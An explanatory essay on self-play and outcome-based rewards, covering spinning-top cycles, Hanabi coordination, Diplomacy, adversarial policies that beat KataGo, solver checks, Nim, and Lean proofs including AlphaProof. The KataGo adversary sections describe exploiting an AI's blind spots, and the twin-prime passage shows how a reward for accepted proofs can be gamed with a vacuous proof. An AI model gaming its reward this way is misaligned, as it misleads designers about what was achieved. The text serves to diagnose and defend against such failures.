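Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain that sound self-play methods converge to such a policy. With enough computing power and memory, self-play could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game. The proofs assume that the learner keeps visiting every position and stores a separate value for each one instead of estimating values with a neural network.

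For many methods, the guarantee also covers only the average of all the policies used during training, not the latest one. One such method is regret matching, in which a player gradually favours the moves that would have done better in the past. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues note in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) that getting within ε of an unbeatable policy takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so halving the error can take four times as long.

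Chess, Go and backgammon meet the theory's conditions on the game, but AlphaZero and TD-Gammon did not meet those on the method, because they used neural networks and trained on only a tiny fraction of all positions. The theory makes their success less surprising, but it doesn't guarantee that they have no weaknesses.

A policy that no one can beat on average may miss easy wins. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option a third of the time breaks even against everyone, including someone who always plays rock. Playing paper would beat that opponent every time.

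### Cycles and spinning tops

Rock-paper-scissors also shows how self-play can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a learner always plays rock. Training against a copy of itself teaches it to play paper, training against the new copy teaches it to play scissors, and another round returns it to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the learner never gets better. Training against a mixture of all its earlier versions breaks the cycle, because the mixture approaches equal shares of rock, paper and scissors.

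In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) set out to explain why such cycles had not ruined self-play in games that people enjoy. They picture all the policies for a game arranged as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many policies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to nearly everyone. It is wider in the middle, where many styles of play have different strengths and weaknesses.

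The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, each of which beats the next, with the last beating the first. In their proof, each player starts by filling one half of the board with stones, in an order that encodes an identification number. A player can fill 180 points in more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ orders, so each policy can have its own number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table, and the player listed as the loser resigns.

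No one who wanted to win would play like this, so the proof does not show that learners run into such cycles in practice. To test the wider idea, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players for each of several real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. Most were search programs with different settings, and some were designed to lose. The results had the predicted shape, although 1,000 players are a tiny sample of the possible policies. *JiangJun (2023)* reports the same shape in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) played by people.

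How many opponents a learner needs depends on which styles of play beat which. Suppose attackers beat defenders, defenders beat tricksters and tricksters beat attackers, while an expert beats all three. A learner that only has to beat its latest version could go from defender to attacker to trickster and back to defender. If it has to beat all three styles, it can succeed only by becoming an expert.

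Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by simulating training with pools of different sizes. They started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest player in the pool with the weakest available one that beat the pool on average. Training cycled when the pool was small, but once the pool was large enough, it reached the strongest player in almost every real game. One opponent was enough in an artificial game where the more skilled player always had the advantage, while no pool was large enough in another made up entirely of cycles.

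A program that has good search or has learned from human games starts training at a higher skill level, where there are fewer styles of play to cover. That may be why AlphaZero, which searched before every move, could train against itself alone. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included opponents trained to find its weaknesses. This explanation fits both programs, but Czarnecki and colleagues did not test it by training either of them differently.

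### When a learner and its copy stop improving

Self-play can also stall without cycling. Pollack and Blair describe training as a game between a teacher, which looks for weaknesses, and a student, which tries to avoid correction. Both can do well if they avoid hard questions. Pollack and Blair compare this to a schoolteacher who sets easy questions and gets good evaluations in return.

Researchers call this collusion, but the networks do not need to plan it. Suppose a challenger must win three games out of four to replace the champion. If the two networks always draw, no challenger can succeed, and the champion stays in place however badly it plays. The same happens if whichever network moves first always blunders and loses. Each network then wins two games out of four, and training stops.

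Pollack and Blair call these dead ends "mediocre stable states" and suggest that backgammon makes them unlikely. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice make it hard to keep steering the game into the same few positions. A player also can't reliably throw a game with a few bad opening moves, because the opponent may still roll badly. In chess, a designer could instead add random openings or use older versions of the program as opponents. Testing against outside opponents helps reveal the problem, since self-play results look balanced whether both players are good or both are bad.

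### Cooperating with strangers

In cooperative games, a learner can do extremely well with a copy of itself and still be a terrible partner for anyone else. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. Nine are worth 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

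A learner that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine levers because they score more than the tenth. But a separately trained learner will probably settle on a different one. If each is equally likely to choose any of the nine, they match once in nine games and average 0.11 points. They would score much more if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out.

The card game Hanabi has the same problem on a larger scale. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and they can give a limited number of hints about the colour or rank of each other's cards. They share a score, with a maximum of 25, for playing the cards of each colour in order. The rules and scoring are exact, but players who have learned the same convention can use a hint to convey more than a card's colour or rank.

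Hu and colleagues trained 12 programs by self-play, with different random starts and network designs. The programs averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves but 2.52 when playing with each other. In one pair, a program hinted at a certain colour to signal that its partner should discard the first card, but the partner interpreted the hint as a signal to play the second.

Hu and colleagues developed a training method called Other-Play to discourage such private codes. In each training game, it shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player, so one player's blue might be the other's red, and a code that depends on a particular colour stops working. Adding Other-Play raised the programs' average score with each other from 2.52 to 15.32. A version that also learned to predict which of its cards were playable reached 22.07.

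Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. The self-play program averaged 20.99 with separately trained versions that differed only in their random starts, so it was not especially poor at working with other programs.

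Other-Play needs the designer to know which parts of the game are interchangeable, such as the colours in Hanabi, but it seems to tolerate differences in how people program it. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained partners with 11 versions of the method for another cooperative game, Yokai. Pairs averaged 4.89 points when both partners came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions.

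Programs can agree with each other and still not play well with people. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested Hanabi programs with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. They also gave language models a written description of those conventions and had them write Hanabi programs as ordinary code.

| Program | With itself | With separately made versions | With the bot |
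|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| Self-play that encourages varied moves | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 |

Encouraging varied moves during training made separately trained programs almost perfect partners for each other, but it barely helped them with the bot. Claude's code scored lower with itself but far higher with the bot. The last program in the table combined the two approaches by learning through self-play with an extra penalty for departing from the moves that GPT-6 Astra's code would make. It scored higher with the bot than the 21.05 the bot scored with its own copy.

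If the designer wants an agent that can play Hanabi with people, ordinary self-play is a specification failure, because the agent is rewarded only for games with a copy of itself. The mistake is the choice of training partner, since the rules and scoring are correct.

Diplomacy shows that a game can have this problem even if its players compete. Seven players fight for control of a map of Europe, and whoever holds 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. Armies can support each other's moves, so players often need help from rivals. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

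In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without any human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version with the same map and winning condition. In the seven-player game, one program based on human play did extremely badly against six copies of DORA. But one copy of DORA playing against six programs based on human play did worse than they did. DORA had learned a way of playing that worked only if most of the other players played the same way.

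Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) argue that even unlimited computing power would not solve this problem. There may be countless workable conventions for cooperating, and people use only a few of them. A program that invented its own language through self-play would almost certainly not speak English. Self-play can still succeed outside two-player zero-sum games, but without a theoretical guarantee. It succeeded in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate.

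Their solution was to keep the program close to human play. They first trained a policy τ to imitate human games, and then had their new program, Diplodocus, choose its policy π by maximising

u(π) − λ D(π‖τ).

Here u is the expected reward from the game, D measures how far π departs from human play, and λ sets the weight given to D. With a very large λ, the program imitates people, and with λ = 0 it ignores how they play. During training, Diplodocus modelled the players with a range of values for λ, but used a low value for its own moves. It could therefore predict roughly human behaviour from the others while looking for the best response to it.

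Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one program and six people in each game. The two versions had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games. Unlike AlphaZero, they needed records of human games to reach that level.

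## Checking the trained player against the reward

A program scores evenly against its own copy whether it plays well or badly, so the designer needs another way to find its mistakes. To know what to repair, the designer also has to determine whether the reward encouraged the mistake or training failed to remove it.

Bad behaviour in a trained agent can come from a specification failure or a learning failure. To tell which, we can use the reward to score both the bad behaviour and a better one that the agent could have carried out. If the bad behaviour scores at least as high, there is a specification failure, because the reward is wrong and more training will not help. If it scores lower, the reward ranks the two correctly and training fell short, which is a learning failure.

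In the earlier chess trap, taking the queen is a specification failure if the reward counts captures. If the reward counts only the result, taking the queen is a learning failure, because it earns −1 and taking the knight does better on average.

### The early pass

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for mistakes in the play of KataGo, an open-source Go program, by training an adversary, a program whose only goal is to beat KataGo. The adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run that network on any position but did not need to see its weights.

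A new adversary with random weights would lose almost every game against the finished KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. They switched to stronger versions as it began to win.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when that network played without search. Even without search, the network plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and human amateurs can beat the adversary.

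The adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass too soon. It secures one corner and leaves scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under Tromp and Taylor's scoring, KataGo loses much of its territory because of the scattered stones, just as Black lost points because of the dead stone at a5 in the 5×5 example.

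Human players would normally remove the scattered stones as dead, and KataGo would win. KataGo also has optional settings for playing with people, including one that encourages it to pass when the game seems nearly over. So some readers suspected that KataGo was following human custom, not making a mistake.

Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those settings off. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input, and they used a version of Tromp and Taylor's rules that was at least as common in its training as any other set. This version removes dead stones, but only from areas so secure that their owner could keep passing without losing the area. KataGo's developer estimated that these rules were used in a few per cent of the training games, or as many as 20% if one ignores small differences in other rules.

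The reply's diagnosis of a learning failure is convincing, because KataGo lost by passing early under the rules it was set to play and would have won by capturing the stones first. But for a designer who wanted a program for human-style games, Tromp and Taylor's scoring would be the wrong reward, and the adversary's wins would be weak evidence of how well KataGo plays those games.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

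### The ring

A second adversary, trained against the version of KataGo that could no longer pass early, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones and then captures the whole ring. The disputed scoring of dead stones does not matter here, because the adversary takes the captured stones off the board.

The second adversary won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo used no search. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the original version without the passing ban, it won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move. With 50 games, the margin of error on the 72% figure is about 12 percentage points. That much search takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

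For most of a typical game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often falls sharply one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes a game in which KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the right move.

Losing the ring is a learning failure, because it loses the game. On AlphaZero's scale, a 99% chance of winning is a value of 0.98. If the player then loses, the penalty for that forecast is (−1 − 0.98)² = 3.92, close to the maximum of 4. The result therefore corrects this mistake about as strongly as it can, but only if the position comes up in training, and such rings were presumably rare in KataGo's games against itself.

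Unlike the Hanabi programs' private codes, KataGo's weakness would disappear with perfect learning, because an unbeatable Go policy would not keep losing rings of stones to a player that amateurs can beat.

The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. In Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top model, such cycles become rarer as skill rises, but this one includes a player far above human level.

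People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap.

### Retraining KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This was the right kind of fix for a learning failure because it left the reward unchanged and gave KataGo practice where it was weak. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo used 4,096 steps per move.

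In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. For one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches and combines the results, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which would fail on large rings.

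| Version attacked | Adversary's wins at 65,536 search steps per move |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer trained by self-play | 78% |

Each version faced a different adversary, so the defences can't be ranked from the table. The rise from 27% to 56%, for example, might come from a better adversary. But every version lost far too often to a style of play that a human could handle, and all four adversaries used some form of the ring. The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining explanation, because an opponent that plays the same way may never expose the mistake.

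They also found a weakness that didn't involve rings. Against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps, one adversary won 91% of its games by setting up positions where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbade it because the capture would repeat an earlier position, so the adversary's dead group came back to life. KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

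These tests stop at the May 2024 network, so they do not show how well the 2026 versions defend their rings. A match in July 2026 tested ordinary play. 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game to KataGo but won the next two.

Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours plus extra time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. In the second game he chose an opening that quickly settled large parts of the board, then protected his lead. This strategy is quite unlike the ring attack, so the match is weak evidence about whether the attack still works. It does suggest that KataGo, at 20 seconds a move, could also improve in ordinary play.

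### Games with known answers

A solver is a program that computes perfect play exactly, so it can check every move, whereas an adversary can find only some mistakes. Exact solving is possible only for fairly small games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with a solver's.

Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares. Players take turns removing a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. A program solves the game by working backwards from that last square. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost otherwise.

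For each game, the researchers trained one program on results alone and another with extra guidance from the solver. Each program then played 60 full games against itself.

| Game | Training | Perfect games | Moves matching the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Results only | 0 of 60 | 78.5% |
| Connect Four | With solver | 0 of 60 | 84.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Results only | 0 of 60 | 60.9% |
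| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver | 34 of 60 | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Results only | 0 of 60 | 47.4% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver | 60 of 60 | 100% |

The Connect Four figures make the programs look somewhat worse than they were. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, while a reward for the result is the same however long the game lasts. In one game that Kong and colleagues print, the program's third move counted as a mistake only because it lost slightly sooner than necessary. The Chomp figures don't have this problem, because the comparison covers only positions with a winning move, and every mismatch turns a won position into a lost one.

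In the same Connect Four game, the program started in the sixth column, which loses against perfect play, although the first player can force a win by starting in the centre column. It won anyway because its copy made mistakes later. Across the 60 games, players won from 117 of the 814 positions that lose against perfect play.

So a bad move can earn +1 in a single game. The test for the two kinds of failure has to use the average reward against the opponents the designer cares about. Playing the sixth column always earns −1 against a perfect opponent, so choosing it is a learning failure. But wins like this one slow learning, because they reward the mistake.

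The program trained on results alone played Chomp much better on square boards than on non-square ones. On 9×9 and 10×10 boards, it made no mistakes in the games that Kong and colleagues print. It began by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length. After that, it only had to mirror the opponent's moves, answering a move in the row with the same move in the column and vice versa. Non-square boards have no such simple rule, and there the program usually went wrong on its first move.

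The solver's guidance was an extra term in the training loss:

L = L_policy + L_value + λ L_aux.

The first two terms train the network to match the search's moves and predict the result, as in AlphaZero. L_aux is small when the network gives a high probability to the solver's best moves, and λ sets its weight. If there is one best move, L_aux is about 1.6 when the network gives it a probability of 0.2 and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9.

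Because the network, the search and the reward for winning stayed the same, the perfect games on the 10×11 board show that the network could play perfectly from the normal start, and that the results alone had not taught it to. But from random positions on that board, it found a winning move in only 29 out of 35.

### Extra things to predict

Most games have no solver, but a program can learn more from a finished game than who won. KataGo's network also learns to predict the owner of each point and the opponent's next move, which researchers call auxiliary targets.

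The predictions share most of the network. Its early layers turn the position into internal features, and separate outputs use those features to choose moves, forecast the winner and forecast who will own each point. Correcting a wrong ownership forecast adjusts the shared layers, which also improves the features that the other outputs use. Each game on a 19×19 board gives 361 ownership answers to train on, compared with one for the result.

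According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo does not use these extra outputs when it plays, so deleting the ownership output after training would not change its moves. The ownership target therefore speeds up learning without changing the goal, because KataGo gets no reward just for owning more points. KataGo's separate score term, however, does affect which moves the search chooses.

Auxiliary targets also helped the adversaries. The adversaries lost nearly every game at first, so the results gave them almost nothing to learn from. But ownership of each point varied from game to game, and their networks could still learn about Go from that.

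The solver's guidance is less neutral, since it directly changes which moves the network proposes. In Chomp, the guidance matches the reward because the solver only marks winning moves. In Connect Four, it also trains the program to prefer quick wins, which the reward does not favor.

### Nim

Nim shows how badly learning can fail with a perfect reward. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find a winning move, write the pile sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move is lost. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 look like this:

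```
3   0 1 1
4   1 0 0
5   1 0 1
```

When Nim piles of 3, 4 and 5 are written in binary, the middle column has a single 1. Taking two counters from the pile of three leaves 1, 4 and 5. Every column then has an even number of 1s, so the opponent will lose if the player makes no mistakes.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Nim. The programs learned to play on small boards, but on large ones their networks did no better than chance at choosing moves or judging who was winning. They could handle fewer than ten piles, although the researchers had expected 50 or more based only on the difficulty of learning to tell odd from even. Adjusting the training settings made little difference.

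Zhou and Riis explain this by imagining that part of the board is covered. In Go, the visible part usually gives some idea of who is ahead, but in Nim it usually gives none. If every pile can hold from 0 to 7 counters and one pile is hidden, exactly one of its eight possible sizes makes the position a loss, whatever the other piles are. A network that processes most of a Nim position correctly therefore gets no credit for being nearly right and has little to learn from.

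Nim has complete rules and is trivial to simulate, and self-play provides an equally matched opponent. The reward accurately specifies the goal of the game, but this method could not learn from it on large boards.

Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like Nim with piles of three and two, and tested Leela Chess Zero on it. Its network gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the only winning move, but searching a few positions was enough to correct this. On a large Nim board, search can't correct the network's errors, because the positions it reaches are just as hard for the network to judge.

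Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. The Chomp program that played 60 perfect games on the 10×11 board was a champion in those games but not an expert. KataGo's adversaries beat it by steering games towards positions where it fails to find the best move.

### Would more computing power help?

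More search during play helps KataGo, but slowly. Increasing it from 4,096 steps per move to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, reduced the ring adversary's win rate against the original version from 97.3% to 72%.

More ordinary training looks no more promising, since KataGo had already trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one GPU without learning to protect its rings. Training KataGo on the troublesome positions worked much better, but mainly against attacks it had already faced. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore want ways to find many different attacks using less computation, and also suggest methods that train a population of players.

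Some of their results are encouraging. A new adversary with less than 5% of the defended KataGo's computing won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind could plausibly make KataGo require too much computing to exploit.

More computation would probably help a lot at Connect Four. Kong and colleagues trained each Connect Four program on only 14,000 games, and each program for the rectangular Chomp boards on 7,000, while AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. Their results come from short training runs, so they are weak evidence of how well AlphaZero's method could eventually play.

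Nim is the hardest case. With up to seven counters in a pile, five piles allow 32,768 positions, which a program could memorise, but twenty piles allow more than 10¹⁸. In an account by Queen Mary University of London, Riis suggests that future systems may need methods that capture abstract structure. But a better representation can be hard to find. When Kong and colleagues gave their Chomp program the three most recent positions instead of one, an idea from work on Nim, its match rate on the 9×10 board fell from 60.9% to 48.3%.

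### A procedure for checking

1. Write down the rules, the amount of search and the kinds of opponent that the player should be able to handle. Test it under the rules it trained on, and test separately under any other rules that its users will follow.

2. If the game has a solver, compare the player's moves with perfect play, both in full games and from random legal positions. Count moves that change the result separately from those that only delay a win or hasten a loss. For a game too large to solve, check the parts that have known answers. Husna and Müller (2025), for example, test KataGo against perfect play on Go endgame puzzles.

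3. If there is no solver, train an adversary against a fixed copy of the player. Start it against weaker versions, and record how much computing it needs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a cheaper method, MADRID, which searches for situations that the player handles badly without training an adversary.

4. Check that the adversary has found a weakness and isn't just a better player. Have it play a third opponent that the tested player beats easily. If the adversary loses to that opponent, it is exploiting a particular mistake.

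5. Treat a failed attack with caution. An adversary that wins none of 50 games could still have a true win rate of almost 6%, and a different adversary might do much better.

6. For each mistake, compare the average reward of the bad behaviour with that of a better alternative. If the bad behaviour scores at least as high, correct the reward, the rules or what the agent is able to do. If it scores lower, leave the reward alone and train on more positions like the one that caused the mistake.

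7. After retraining, train a new adversary against the repaired player. The old one won none of its 50 games against the retrained KataGo, but after further training it won nearly half.

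## Carrying the method to proofs and programs

Mathematical proofs and computer programs are natural places to try rewarding results alone outside games, because a computer can score both. A proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, while tests check only a sample of what a program does. A designer can ask the same questions about both tasks as about a game: what counts as success, whether the rules leave gaps, whether the simulator is exact, and where problems of the right difficulty come from.

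### How Lean accepts a proof

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems by computer. The user writes a theorem in Lean and then enters tactics, which are commands that each change what is left to prove. The table shows the steps of a proof that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

| Tactic | Left to prove |
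|---|---|
| (start) | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| intro h | Q ∧ P, assuming P ∧ Q under the name h |
| constructor | Q, and separately P |
| exact h.2 | P |
| exact h.1 | nothing |

The tactic "exact h.2" proves Q with the second half of h. If the user had typed "exact h.1" instead, Lean would have reported an error, because the first half of h proves P.

While the user works, the tactics assemble a complete record of the argument, called a proof term. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks this term against fixed rules of logic. A faulty tactic therefore cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is faulty too. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof-writing one of the best uses for language models. If a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

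Proving a theorem in Lean is much like playing chess. The theorem is the starting position, the tactics are the moves, and an empty list of goals is checkmate. But Lean has no fixed list of legal moves. A tactic can be any piece of text, and the program checks whether it is legal by running it. The rules of logic don't end a failed attempt either, so the designer has to set a time limit. The theorem may still be true when time runs out, so a timeout is not equivalent to a loss.

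The designer also has to close a few gaps around the kernel. Lean lets users mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and add axioms, which it accepts without proof. Anyone who adds a contradiction as an axiom can prove everything. DeepMind's AlphaProof, a program that learned to write Lean proofs, therefore had each finished proof run through the standard version of Lean to confirm that it used only the three axioms built into the system (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Its developers also limited the size of numbers that Lean would compute with, since a single tactic could otherwise tie up the machine, as a distant move crashed the tic-tac-toe programs.

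### A theorem that says the wrong thing

Lean checks that a proof proves the formal statement. It cannot check that the statement says what its author meant.

The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Put another way, for every number n there is a number p such that p is greater than n and both p and p + 2 are prime. Someone translating this into Lean might get one symbol wrong:

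```
meant:    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2))
written:  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2))
```

The second line asks only for a p such that, *if* p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. Choose p = 0. Zero is not greater than any natural number, so the condition is false, and in logic an if-then statement with a false condition is true. The whole proof fits on one line:

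```
fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

Lean correctly accepts this, because the statement as written is true. But a program rewarded for accepted proofs would get the same reward for this line as for a proof of the real conjecture, and it would almost certainly find this line first. This is a specification failure if the designer wanted to know about twin primes.

One way to catch such a mistake is to make the statement false and check whether the proof still works. Replacing p + 2 with p + 1 should make the statement false, because 2 and 3 are the only consecutive primes. The written version still holds after this change, with p = 0, so it cannot be a statement about primes. Lean's conventions can also mislead a translator. For natural numbers, Lean computes 3 − 5 as 0, and it defines division by zero as 0.

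### Where AlphaProof got its problems

AlphaProof combines a neural network with a search adapted from AlphaZero. The network reads the remaining goals, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps are left. The search tries the tactics in Lean, which returns the exact new goals. Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean, whereas AlphaZero's network started untrained.

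In chess self-play, the opponent can improve along with the learner, and games that all begin from one position can reach any other. Theorem proving has no such opponent, and each theorem is a separate starting point, so AlphaProof needed a huge supply of problems, far more than people had formalised.

The researchers had a language model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing about 80 million versions in all. Many were wrong. On a test set of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the model translated 60% correctly with one attempt at each. These errors did little harm during training, because a mistranslated problem, even one made easy by an error like the twin prime mistake, is still a definite statement that the program can try to prove or disprove.

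A part of the system called the matchmaker chose which problem to attempt next and picked at random whether the program should prove or disprove it. It favoured new problems and those the program had solved in some recent attempts but not all, for the same reason that a chess learner gains most from an equal opponent. After a failure, the matchmaker allowed a longer search.

In chess, self-play provides this grading of difficulty as a by-product. For AlphaProof, translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days, compared with 80,000 for the main stage of reinforcement learning.

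For each of the hardest theorems, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trained on those variants along with the original theorem. The table gives AlphaProof's results on past IMO problems, excluding geometry.

| Computing per problem | Solved |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% |
| 12 hours on one TPU | 43.7% |
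| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 58.3% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It took two to three days on each. A separate DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems by hand for this test. A translation error that is harmless in training would have led AlphaProof to a valid proof of something the IMO had not asked.

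AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. With its largest compute budget, it solved 20.3% of past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7% in number theory. These were learning failures, because a correct proof would have been rewarded but AlphaProof did not find one. The translator was also least accurate in combinatorics, where 33.3% of its translations were correct, so AlphaProof may have had fewer realistic combinatorics problems to practise on.

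AlphaProof's reward is not quite an outcome reward. It loses 1 for every tactic, so a ten-step proof earns −10 and a hundred-step proof −100. If a proof splits into separate branches, only the longest counts: branches of three and seven steps cost 7, while two branches of five cost 5. The search converts an estimate of T remaining steps into the value

Q = γ^(T − 1),

where γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ were 0.99, a goal one step from its proof would be worth 1, a goal 11 steps away 0.90 and a goal 101 steps away 0.37. A mathematician who wants any valid proof would not care about its length, so this reward adds a preference, like Leela's small bonus for quick wins. The preference does not bring in false proofs, because the network learns only from attempts that Lean has verified.

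### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a Claude model's proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later. Both companies supplied Lean versions.

The conjecture concerns two ways of computing a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the two differ only in their signs at every size, yet the determinant is quick to compute while the best known method for the permanent needs work that keeps doubling as the table grows. Valiant conjectured that no short method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent. VP is the class of formulas that have short methods, and VNP is a wider class that includes the permanent.

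*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and that its Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark of its time, at about 60,000 lines in a similar system.

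Nobody has to read all of those lines to trust the steps. As 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out, people do have to read the definitions and the final statement, because Lean cannot check whether they match the theorem in the paper. Checking the match takes some knowledge of the subject. Anthropic's theorem covers every field, a kind of number system, including those where 1 + 1 = 0. In those fields, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and the theorem needs a different formula. A translator who used the permanent throughout would have stated a false theorem.

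*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. A second formalisation gives readers another way to check the statement, since they can try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Hubert and colleagues tested their translator this way, using a small version of AlphaProof to try to prove the translator's output equivalent to an expert's translation.

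Valiant's conjecture was worth proving because mathematicians had cared about it for 47 years. Lean would also have accepted a 73,000-line proof of something pointless, since no checker assesses the quality of research.

### Three tests and a wrong program

Most programmers judge code by running tests. Each test gives the program an input and compares its output with the right answer.

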